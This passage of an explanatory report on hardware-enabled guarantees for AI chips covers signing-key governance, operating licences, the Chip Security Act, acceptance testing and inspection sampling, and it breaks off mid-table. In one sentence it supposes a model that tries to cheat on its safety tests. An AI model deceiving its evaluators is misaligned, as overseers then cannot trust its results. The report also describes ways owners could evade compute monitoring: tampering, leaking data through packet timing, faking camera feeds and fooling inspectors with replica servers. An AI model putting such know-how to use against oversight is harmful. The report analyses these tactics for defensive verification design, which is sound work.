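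The estimates leave out the work of combining the four results, although Petrie and Aarne consider ease of integration the main uncertainty. They recommend finding out early how often accelerators need maintenance and whether that could be reduced. They also want precise measurements of when accelerators carry out instructions and change their memory, because a guarantee processor that reads the memory at the wrong moment could flag honest work as cheating.

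IFP proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a prototype that works in a relevant environment (technology readiness level 5 or 6 out of 9). Industry would then take the design to full maturity. Petrie and Aarne hope for deployment within 2 to 4 years, while IFP allows three years just for the prototype. IFP's estimate isn't independent, since the essay's author also worked on the three-part flexHEG report, but its schedule seems more realistic for a system that states are supposed to rely on.

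### What existed by late 2026

The clearest example of working hardware is a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution. This retrofit measures from outside the accelerator, so it can provide evidence about a workload but can't block it. Petrie and Aarne mention the prototype only briefly and give no figures for how well it distinguishes between types of workload.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures when nobody was trying to fool them. Nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. The classifiers used network, processor and memory activity as well as power, and no published study gives the false-positive rate for detecting training from power use alone. If a monitor misclassified 5% of honest jobs, a data centre that ran 10,000 of them would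 face 500 false accusations. Power measurements are more useful for checking other evidence than as the sole basis for an accusation.

The largest documented round of funding came in 2024, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) announced about $4.1 million in recommended grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was to provide $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

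| Recipient | Recommended grant |
|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $778,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila | $29,000 |
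| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

About three-quarters of the money was for three companies: Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec. The Survival and Flourishing Fund described the grants as general support and warned that some might not go ahead. The announcement does not show that any devices have been finished. Even if every grant went ahead, $4.1 million would pay for only about 21 person-years at $190,000 each, less than half the minimum for the roadmap.

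The published technical results cover separate pieces of the system. Pauls, Haas and Verma have a chip layout with a hardware gate around a small accelerator, and the University of Vermont and Marvell have a circuit that destroys the source of its own key. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed on-chip compute metering as a plausible idea without a working prototype. Companies may have made more progress in private, but a rival state can't rely on a device it has never been able to examine.

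Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning huge data centres for 2025 to 2030 and might keep using the hardware long after. This schedule was already tight when they published the roadmap in April 2025, since a fully funded project starting then would have taken 2 to 4 years, reaching deployment between April 2027 and April 2029. A project that started at the end of 2026 would finish between late 2028 and late 2030, assuming easy integration.

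The 2027 target is therefore no longer realistic for the full design. Some data centres could still have verification software, seals and cameras by the end of that year, and perhaps licensing firmware if a manufacturer agreed to sign it. This might be enough for domestic oversight, or for a limited agreement between states that allow frequent inspections. An integrated guarantee processor could not ship before January 2028, even if a chip designer started in January 2027 and finished in a year, the shortest time Petrie and Aarne consider possible.

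## Deciding who may update, license or require the devices

A guarantee processor runs any rules that carry the right signatures. Whoever holds the signing keys can tighten a limit, grant an exemption or, on a device that enforces rules, stop the accelerator from working. The designer has to choose the keyholders before the first device leaves the factory, because after that only those keyholders can change who holds the keys.

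### How a device accepts new rules

Aarne and Petrie propose loading the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states. When the device receives an update, it checks the signatures against these keys and installs the update only if enough approvers have signed. In a k-of-n scheme, any k of the n approvers are enough.

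Take five states, A to E, and a threshold of three. Any three can impose a rule on all five. Two can't stop them, so blocking a rule takes three refusals. In general it takes n − k + 1. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few.)

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to block | Honest signatures a thief with one stolen key still needs | After one party withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 1 | Any 2 of the other 4 can impose a rule |
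| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | Any 3 of the other 4 can impose a rule |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 3 | All of the other 4 must agree |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 4 | Nobody can change the rules |

Under the three-of-five scheme, a thief who steals A's key still needs two more signatures. The most likely danger is that B and C want a rule the others have refused, and the stolen key supplies the third signature. A can ask the others to replace its key through an ordinary update, but each device will accept the old key until it installs that update. A thief with three keys could rewrite the rules and remove the honest parties from the list.

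If a state withdraws, its accelerators stay under the existing rules. The state also keeps a working key until an update removes it, so it could still help two others pass a rule. If three of the five states withdrew, the remaining two could not approve anything on their own, including an update to lower the threshold.

With a threshold of two, A and B could also approve one rule while C and D approve a contradictory one. With a threshold of three out of five, any two approving groups share at least one member, so contradictory rules could both pass only if someone signed both.

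Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires every approver to sign. They worry that if only k of n approvers had to sign, several states could agree to slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one rival uses, so they expect major states to insist on a veto. But requiring unanimity lets the party least worried about a risk decide whether there will be a rule against it, and negotiations take longer as the number of approvers grows. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving smaller states a say by having them share one approver's seat.

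Requiring unanimity seems the more realistic choice for a treaty between a few rivals. It also makes a stolen key almost useless for imposing rules, but a lost key would stop all updates. Each state would therefore need backup copies of its key, which a thief could steal.

### When the rules expire

Where updates are compulsory, a device would lock when its rules expired. The rules would usually last three months, but Aarne and Petrie would shorten this to perhaps one month for the first versions, because bugs in those versions will need quick fixes.

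If every approver has to sign the next update, any one of them can threaten to lock all the accelerators in the world by refusing. A state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own devices would have a strong reason to do it. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current rules without changing them.

This would let three of the five states secretly extend the old version for use in their own data centres, even if all five had signed a stricter limit. Devices running the old version could not detect that a new one exists. Inspectors could request an attestation of every device's version, but an owner could claim that some devices had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that would number everything it signs and block the signing of two conflicting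 versions. They leave the details to further research. Trust in every update would then depend on a handful of enclosures, each held by a state with a reason to open it.

Some people might welcome a veto over the whole industry because they think a technology this dangerous should advance only with everyone's consent. Aarne and Petrie think this could work if the veto covered only accelerators used for research and development, while those running existing services continued under simpler rules.

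### Operating licences

A rule usually applies to every device, whereas an operating licence can target one owner or one chip. Petrie and colleagues call refusing to renew a licence the only reliable way to switch a device off remotely. The owner controls what reaches the device, so they can block a command to stop, but they can't forge a new licence.

The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. It needs only a firmware update on chips with suitable security features, and the chips don't need an internet connection. A regulator signs a small file that names one chip, gives the licence a number and grants an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip then does the following:

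1. It confirms that the licence names this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence already used, that the allowance is reasonable and that the signature is the regulator's.
2. It permanently records the licence number, so that the owner can't use the licence again.
3. It adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
4. It reduces the meter as the cycles pass. At zero, it stops and looks for another licence.

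Petrie's example licence grants 10^15 cycles, which would last almost seven days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Counting cycles avoids the need for a clock that the owner can't reset. However, unused licences never expire, so an owner who expects trouble could stockpile them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before issuing it more. A chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance, unless it has secure, rewritable memory.

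The number of licences may also be limited. Petrie proposes recording licences in the chip's spare one-time fuses, and there may be only tens or hundreds of these. The table assumes 100 fuses, with each licence using one. It also assumes that a thief has 10,000 accelerators, each with a full licence and performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Length of licence | Work the stolen accelerators could do | Share of a 10^26 FLOP training run | Licences a year for 100,000 accelerators | Time until the fuses run out |
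|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.3% | 36.5 million | 100 days |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2% | 5.2 million | 1.9 years |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 10% | 1.2 million | 8.2 years |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 31% | 406,000 | 25 years |
| 1 year | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 126% | 100,000 | 100 years |

Short licences limit what a thief can do and let a regulator act quickly in an emergency. But if a cyberattack shuts down the regulator's office, honest owners with one-week licences could all lose the use of their devices within a week. Frequent renewals also give the regulator more opportunities to make demands. On these assumptions, 30 days looks like a fair compromise, though restarts would use up the fuses faster. A guarantee processor with its own secure memory and clock wouldn't be limited by the supply of fuses.

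Anyone who steals the regulator's key can issue licences for every chip. Petrie would reduce this risk by requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signing key is at least as valuable to a thief, who could use it to approve firmware with no licensing at all. Petrie thinks manufacturers should distribute licences but not decide who gets them, because refusing a customer would hurt their business and reputation.

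Requiring more signatures has the opposite effect on licences from its effect on rules. If any one of five governments can license an accelerator, the accelerator stops working only if all five refuse, whereas if all five must sign, any one of them can shut it down. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one government issue licences, as a protection against abuse. This would work, but it would also let each government keep licensing its own companies while they broke the agreement.

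### Rules that nobody can revoke

A device could also have a permanent set of permissions, called a baseline ruleset, that would still apply after its rules or licence had expired. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset might let owners run anything they like on a small cluster with slow connections to the outside. It might also allow approved work, such as running a model that the authorities had confirmed to be safe.

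This would make disagreements less dangerous, because a failed negotiation would no longer stop every accelerator. An outvoted state could keep its existing services running, but it would still be shut out of frontier research. Aarne and Petrie think major states would not accept that indefinitely.

The drawback is that nobody could repair the baseline, because signatories who can't revoke it also can't patch the software that applies it. If an owner found a way to make 10,000 connected accelerators look like 1,000 separate clusters of ten, the owner could train anything on them, and the only remedy would be to replace the devices. An approved model might also turn out to be dangerous years later.

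Even a flawless baseline becomes more permissive as algorithms improve. If it allowed runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, and the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold every year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would fall within the limit in just over four years.

A safer version would let the signatories narrow the baseline only by unanimous agreement, even if three of five were enough for ordinary rules. The baseline would no longer be strictly irrevocable, but the group could repair a serious flaw, and each state could still veto any loss of its protection. Aarne and Petrie consider any baseline technically very challenging for early devices and would leave it for later versions.

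Aarne and Petrie also describe a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. The simplest way to build one is to leave out forced updates, since owners will install only the updates that give them more freedom. This protects owners from abusive new rules, but it also means nobody can make them install a security patch. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit the period after a major AI accident, when states might ban all large workloads at first and then add exceptions.

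### What states could use the devices for

Aarne and Petrie consider four dangers: malicious use, loss of control of AI systems, unsafe military AI, and a sudden shift in the balance of power. How useful the devices are depends heavily on how many accelerators have them. If only the leading training centres have them, nobody can rule out secret training elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie would eventually put the devices in all new data-centre AI chips. They would probably exempt gaming GPUs, because they expect intelligence agencies and inspectors to notice anyone collecting enough of them for a large cluster.

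Some uses need only a few devices. A developer whose model tried to cheat on its safety tests could use them to prove this to other governments, which might otherwise suspect that the claim was a trick to make them slow down. A set of approved data centres could guarantee that the weights of powerful models never leave them.

Licences could help when a government reports accelerators lost, since it might be hiding them in a secret data centre. A government that really has lost its chips can restore confidence by letting everyone verify that nobody will license them again.

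The balance of power is the hardest case. States could cap the computation used in training, which is fairly practical, but a state with better algorithms would still pull ahead. They could also agree to share their leading models, or give each bloc a veto over much of the others' computing through operating licences. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use this veto regularly. It would be meant to give states that are behind some leverage to slow the leader down or obtain its technology.

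A leading state would probably prefer to promise that its AI will never threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent. Aarne and Petrie think this promise would be very hard to verify in the long run, because verification could require monitoring the state's entire research system for weapons nobody has thought of yet. By the time such weapons appeared, the other states might be too far behind to object. Aarne and Petrie call both kinds of guarantee radical and speculative.

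### Who controls the signatories

The main worry is that whoever controls the signatures can also control other people's computing. Hospitals and banks in a country with no AI industry could come to depend on accelerators that foreign governments can stop. A government could also refuse a company a licence because of its owner's politics. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system has "significant potential for abuse", and that whoever sets the rules can exert great power using very few resources.

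They first reply that devices that only verify add no coercive power, since owners can refuse to answer. For devices that enforce rules, they would require several rival states to approve every rule, keep the devices out of phones and personal computers, and perhaps add a baseline. They also argue that governments will adopt such a system only if they think AI is about as dangerous as nuclear technology. Governments that believe this will supervise AI even without it, probably with less privacy and less say for other countries.

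The reply is fairly convincing for states that hold a signature. If updates require unanimity, China could not use one to restrict American accelerators, or the other way round. Unanimity protects everyone else much less. Five governments could all agree on rules that favour their own companies over those of a sixth country, or that make life difficult for dissidents in all five. A baseline would most help those without a signature, but the early devices wouldn't have one.

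The argument that supervision will come anyway is weaker still. It may explain why states would build the system, but the system could outlast the danger. A government with a working licensing scheme could easily add a new condition, whereas without one it would have to send inspectors or pass a law. The best protection is probably to let owners control updates whenever verification is enough, and to write the keyholders' limits into national law before the devices are in use. Aarne and Petrie also recommend such laws, though they would hardly restrain a state that ignores its own constitution.

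### Who would pay

Petrie and Aarne thought an extra cost of 1–2% would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances ($300–600 on a $30,000 accelerator), 5% under regulation ($1,500) and 20% with high-level political backing ($6,000). A $5,000 unit for a single accelerator would add 17%, so only a government that saw a serious threat would be likely to require it. If four accelerators shared the unit, the extra cost would fall to about 4%, and ordinary regulation might be enough. Mistrust between states also raises the cost. In Aarne and Petrie's example, two blocs each supply a separate processor and enclosure for every device, which might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%.

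Developers may pay for part of the technology to protect their own models. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft that a non-profit task force published in March 2026, sets out security measures meant to withstand operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants AI companies to be able to meet the standard by 2028 or 2029. Besides tamper protection, accelerators would need a secure identity, attestation, encrypted connections and checks that they run only authorised code. According to the draft, current chips do not meet all these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, memory isolation still depends on the server's ordinary processor.

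This list has a lot in common with a flexHEG, but under SL5 the owner holds the keys and decides which code to authorise. Demand for SL5 could therefore fund better enclosures without giving outsiders any reason to trust them. The standard also cuts the protected network off from all external networks, so someone would have to carry operating licences in and signed statements out. Petrie's offline design would suit this, though each delivery would give an attacker another opportunity.

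Export controls are the second likely source of demand. Petrie and colleagues pointed to the US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which set security conditions for some data centres abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, so that incentive has gone. Treaties are the third source, and would create the strongest demand for devices that rivals can trust. But Petrie and colleagues expect states to want treaties only once they are convinced of the danger, perhaps by a serious incident, and by then there might be no time to develop the hardware.

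### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill would direct the Department of Commerce to require a way of checking whether advanced AI chips have been diverted. It would also order a study of further safeguards and require chip manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion.

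*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, under which a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. "Periodic on-site audits or inventories" would count. Commerce would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after enactment to require it, but the mechanism must be feasible on the date of enactment. A full flexHEG doesn't exist, so Commerce could not demand one under the feasibility clause.

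The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final package. Eastland's unnamed sources said the text had changed little. Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

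Supporters say smuggling is already happening on a large scale. In a case described in Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), US prosecutors allege that servers worth about $510 million went to China within a few weeks in 2025, and that the smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors. No court has ruled on these claims. If true, they are a good argument for checking a chip's cryptographic identity, because a replica can't sign with the real chip's key.

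Nvidia and other companies in an industry group objected that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. That objection has become harder to maintain because Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a *MIT Technology Review* report. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, supports tighter controls but thinks the bill is too weak. The bill doesn't require random inspections, so an owner who knows when the auditors are coming could move incriminating equipment out first.

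### Nvidia's software and China's suspicions

Nvidia's existing Fleet Intelligence software might satisfy the Act. It reads data from GPUs and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. It can estimate a chip's location from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the program on the customer's server is open source, and that Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can also attest to their identity and configuration.

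The software was optional at first. Jacobs judged in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do little against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted to become official partners. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for companies that did not comply.

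| | Chip Security Act, as the committee passed it | Fleet Intelligence | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Whether an exported chip has been diverted | A chip's location, health and use | What a chip computed, and possibly its location |
| What it adds | Whatever Commerce chooses, possibly only audits | Software on the customer's server | A guarantee processor and a secure enclosure |
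| Who controls it | The US government | Nvidia and the customer | The owner, one state or a group of states |
| Can it stop the chip? | It doesn't have to | No | Only if configured to enforce rules |

A location check can't show whether a chip in Malaysia is training a dangerous model, or whether a Chinese company is using the chip over the internet. As Petrie and colleagues point out, the check also doesn't need a flexHEG. An enclosure would, however, make it harder to steal the chip's key and use it to answer the check from somewhere else.

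Nvidia publicly rejects anything stronger. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors, because these would be single points of failure that attackers could exploit. He distinguished them from optional software that the user controls. That distinction is less clear now that some customers have to install the location software, although the software still can't disable a chip. Reber's warning is a serious objection to a licensing scheme that relies on one regulator's key, but a weaker objection to one that requires several parties to sign.

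Reber was writing days after the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips but published no technical evidence that the H20 had a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that it did. China's concern is reasonable even if the H20 has no backdoor, because a future update to a chip with location tracking might make it need the US government's permission to run.

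This is a problem for the route that Petrie and colleagues sketch, in which export controls justify the cost of the early devices and states later adopt them for a treaty. Devices controlled only by the US government would be useful for catching smugglers, but they would also confirm what the Chinese regulator suspects. For China to accept the hardware later, the design would have to be published, there would have to be a way to replace the American keys with a jointly chosen set, and China would have to be able to check that no American key still worked.

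## Testing a finished system and comparing it with the alternatives

Chinese engineers would want to test a device with replaced keys before relying on it, and American engineers would want to test any part that China had supplied. Nobody has run a full set of such tests, because no complete flexHEG exists. Petrie and Aarne ask for most of these tests in their roadmap but don't specify pass marks or an order. It makes sense to start with the tests that are cheapest to repeat, since a later change to the design can invalidate earlier results.

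### Six acceptance tests

Reviewers start with the published design, including the circuits, the firmware, the enclosure drawings and the list of keys that can approve updates. The design passes if they find no backdoor or serious flaw. The organisers can measure how thorough the reviewers are by planting flaws. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted flaws, they have probably missed about a quarter of any similar real ones. Even a perfect review doesn't show that the factory built what the documents describe.

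Each side therefore picks finished chips at random, scans them and compares the circuits with the design. Each side should also compile the published firmware itself and check that the hash matches the one in the device's attestation. If the samples match, large-scale sabotage at the factory is unlikely. But scanning usually destroys a chip, so nobody has scanned the ones that go into service, and a scan would miss some alterations.

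The next step is laboratory certification, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor could go through a process similar to FIPS 140-3. A certificate would show that a laboratory had checked one version of the device against a published list of requirements, but not what resources an attack would require. A laboratory examines a few units for a limited time, whereas a state could spend years attacking the device, destroy hundreds of units and employ people who helped design it.

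A certificate for an existing module also provides little evidence about the security of a 1,200-watt accelerator. The changes needed to remove that much heat create new routes of attack that the laboratory never examined. FIPS mainly covers the protection of keys and the cryptography that uses them. A module can pass by erasing its keys, so its certificate is no evidence that an enforcement device would disable the accelerator or that a guarantee processor counts FLOP correctly.

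Independent teams have to try to defeat the enclosure to find out how much an attack costs, and therefore whether it would be profitable. They should have the full design, many devices and a reward for success, and should record the time, equipment and ruined devices behind each successful attack. If they all fail, that shows only that these teams failed with this budget. Even if a team attacks 30 devices and all 30 respond correctly, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 failed attacks in a row and destroy about $9 million of accelerators at $30,000 each, so testers might put heaters in most of the enclosures instead of accelerators.

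A state's own team might also find a working attack and keep it secret for later use, so each side needs to run its own tests. Outside teams that must report their results to everyone would also help.

Trials in a real data centre show whether the device can survive ordinary use. Petrie and Aarne want typical frontier workloads to run efficiently with little setup, and they want maintenance procedures that an owner can't use to disguise tampering. Evaluators should run the accelerators at full power, let them cool, stop a coolant pump, cut the mains supply and have ordinary technicians do the repairs. Passing these trials doesn't show that the device can resist attackers. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one enclosure in 1,000 triggers by mistake each year, about 3,000 enclosures would have to run for a year without a false alarm. If the heat trials lead to a change in the enclosure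 wall, evaluators have to start the attack tests again.

Repair records from these trials could also lower the design's cost by showing that it needs fewer spare accelerators. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would lose about 1.3 in four years, compared with four in the earlier repair example. Three spares would then give a 96% chance of having enough working accelerators, which took seven spares in the earlier example. Frontier training may wear chips out faster, so the trials should include it.

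All five tests end before most of the devices go into service. After that, inspectors have to keep checking whether anyone has altered the devices.

### How many devices to inspect

Suppose a share p of the devices has been altered, and a check recognises an altered device with probability d. The chance that n random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p × d)^n.

The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance in a fleet of 100,000.

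| Altered devices | Checks needed if each recognises every alteration | Checks needed if each recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 299 | 598 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 | 95,000 | No number is enough |

For the first two rows, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet. A fleet of a million devices with 1% altered would also need 299 checks, and a site with 1,000 devices, ten of them altered, would need 258. As with seals, checking a sample works well against a large forbidden training run, but hardly at all against a thief who needs only one device.

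Inspectors could spread the 299 checks over a year, at about 25 a month. The owner would then have a 78% chance of going undetected in any one month, and a month may be long enough to finish a short run.

The column for alterations that inspectors recognise half the time assumes that each miss happens by chance. If the inspectors' method can't detect a certain kind of alteration, checking more devices won't help. Inspectors should use several methods and test them on devices that their own side has secretly altered.

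Inspectors have to choose devices independently across the whole fleet, or count racks instead of devices when they calculate the sample size. Suppose they save time by opening five random racks and checking all 360 accelerators inside. An owner who had altered 1,000 accelerators could have put them all in 14 of the 1,389 racks, and the inspectors would have only a 5% chance of opening one of those 14.

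The owner also must not be able to predict or influence which devices are chosen. The two sides could draw the sample using the kind of joint random number described earlier, which neither can control. The inspectors then need to reach the chosen devices before anyone can swap them.

All of this depends on a complete inventory, because a device that isn't on the list can't be selected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the US Commerce Department has records of how many chips a company has received over time, but not of which ones are at a site now. The department's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although one special category of foreign data centre must keep them and report twice a year. For a treaty, the list should start from the public keys recorded at the factory and be updated after every sale, move, repair or scrapping.

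### Signs that something is wrong

Some signs of failure appear between inspections:

- Missing devices. Every device on the factory's list should either answer a challenge or have a documented end. If 300 of 100,000 are missing, that is only 0.3%, but 300 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three months.
- Silent devices. A failed cable can interrupt the regular "all OK" signals. It is more suspicious if a group of devices in one room goes silent together and comes back a few days later.
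- Unexplained repairs. At the fault rate estimated earlier, 100,000 accelerators have about 38 hardware faults a day, so two invented faults a day would not stand out. Over a year they would add 730 to a total of about 13,800, which inspectors would notice only if they knew the normal rate to within about 5%.
- Many false alarms. The sensors may be badly designed, or the owner may be using real devices to practise attacks. Staff who see false alarms every day will also start to ignore them.
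- Claims that depend on a secret design. If a manufacturer won't let the attack teams see the drawings, their failure is no evidence that a rival who obtained the drawings would fail too.

None of these proves that anyone is cheating, but they are good reasons to add the affected devices to the next inspection, alongside a sample that is still chosen at random.

### Methods that need less trust in a processor

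An evaluator should also ask whether a simpler system would be enough. For example, in June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues proposed a device that fingerprints all the data entering and leaving a cluster. If an auditor had a random sample of the work rerun and the outputs matched the fingerprints, that would be good evidence that nobody had sent the results of undeclared work out through the monitored cables.

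Hashing alone would not expose messages hidden in packet headers or timing. The device would therefore overwrite unused or freely chosen header fields and release packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries almost no information. An owner could still leak data, for example by cutting off answers at chosen moments and blaming hardware faults. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about a kilobit a day this way. That is far too little to steal a model, but enough for a 125-character message, which could contain the result of a secret calculation.

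The fingerprints also don't reveal forbidden work whose results stay in the building, and they don't limit incoming data. The device hasn't been built yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built similar filters that run at that speed.

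Fingerprinting and flexHEG would work well together. Guarantee processors could count the work done inside the cluster while the network device recorded what left it. An owner who had learned to falsify the count would still have to get the results past the network device.

On-site inspectors can count devices, examine seals and check that equipment works, but they can't tell what a chip computed last month, and they can be fooled. In the alleged smuggling case with replica servers, prosecutors say one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking visitors' and staff members' credentials and testing whether equipment runs. They also suggest asking a powered-on chip for a signed attestation, because a serial number sticker is easy to fake. A guarantee processor could provide that attestation, and the inspector could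 check the enclosure around it during the same visit.

Cameras can watch the racks between visits. They may show that nobody opened an enclosure, but they can't show what is being computed inside. Avellar and Grunewald worry that an owner could replace the live video with AI-generated footage. They suggest signing the recordings, placing each camera in view of at least one other, and possibly adding laser scanners that detect movement around the racks. The owner would then have to fake the data from several devices at once. This would suit sealed racks, where any movement near the wall is suspicious unless a repair has been announced.

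Inspectors can check a chip inventory without visiting the site. Avellar and Grunewald propose asking owners to ship randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. They expect this to add only a small fraction to the number of chips that data centres already replace. That seems right for a country with a million accelerators, where 299 requests a year would add about 7% to the 4,500 ordinary replacements. For a single data centre with 100,000 accelerators, the same 299 requests would add about two-thirds. With flexHEG, the owner would have to send a whole sealed tray, because removing one chip would look like tampering, but inspectors could then examine the enclosure in their own laboratory.

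### How the 2026 taxonomies rate them

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or product exists, and "near-term" means that only engineering work remains. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and there is no clear way to build a "speculative" one. Avellar and Grunewald include only methods that could be in place within about a year. They rate each method on how established it is, how much access it needs, and how reliably it would detect cheating by state-linked buyers, shell companies and brokers.

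| Method | Readiness in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Avellar and Grunewald's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | Established, highly effective, invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Not rated | Relatively established, moderately effective, relatively invasive to set up |
| Random chip returns | Not rated | Novel, highly effective, relatively invasive |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Not rated separately |
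| Location from signal delays | Near-term if done in software | Novel, highly effective, not invasive |
| FlexHEG statements | Requires R&D | Not rated |

Both sets of ratings are the authors' judgements, and the ratings for inspections look too generous. Avellar and Grunewald say on-site inspections are difficult for all three kinds of adversary to evade, yet they describe a case in which smugglers allegedly evaded one with stickers and dummy servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls inspections deployable now, but cites a study that considers the most demanding kind "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That kind includes destructive tests of sampled hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, both of which an inspector would need against a state. Inspectors could count and photograph devices now, but they probably can't yet reliably detect skilled alterations.

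Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a different test, which is how small a facility can get before a method stops working. They divide the problem into keeping monitored chips within the rules, stopping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

For monitored chips, Koopmanschap and Barten adopt an arrangement from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). All but the smallest groups of AI chips would be in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient when combined with cameras, network and power measurements, on-chip mechanisms and reruns of declared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI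 Compute* reaches a much less favorable conclusion, because several of the mechanisms a treaty most needs are still at the research stage.

Part of the disagreement comes from Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort, cutting power to the whole building. This needs no new technology, but it stops all permitted work and depends on the host state letting someone else control the switch. They do not analyze sovereignty or mutual verification between states, so their claim of sufficiency seems to assume that the host state will cooperate.

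The two papers also disagree about how long chip manufacturing will stay concentrated in a few companies. This concentration makes it practical to track new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think manufacturing is unlikely to spread in the coming years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that governments could lose the leverage this concentration gives them between about 2032 and 2036, which would leave little time to develop flexHEG and put it into new chips.

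### Chips and models that no test covers

In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme. Similarly, a flexHEG could pass all six tests while undeclared devices go undetected, because the tests apply only to declared devices.

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, think much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually find a large data centre by its cooling equipment, but smaller ones look increasingly ordinary. The table combines their analysis with the earlier assumption that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

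| Size of hidden facility, in H100 equivalents | How easy it is to find | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
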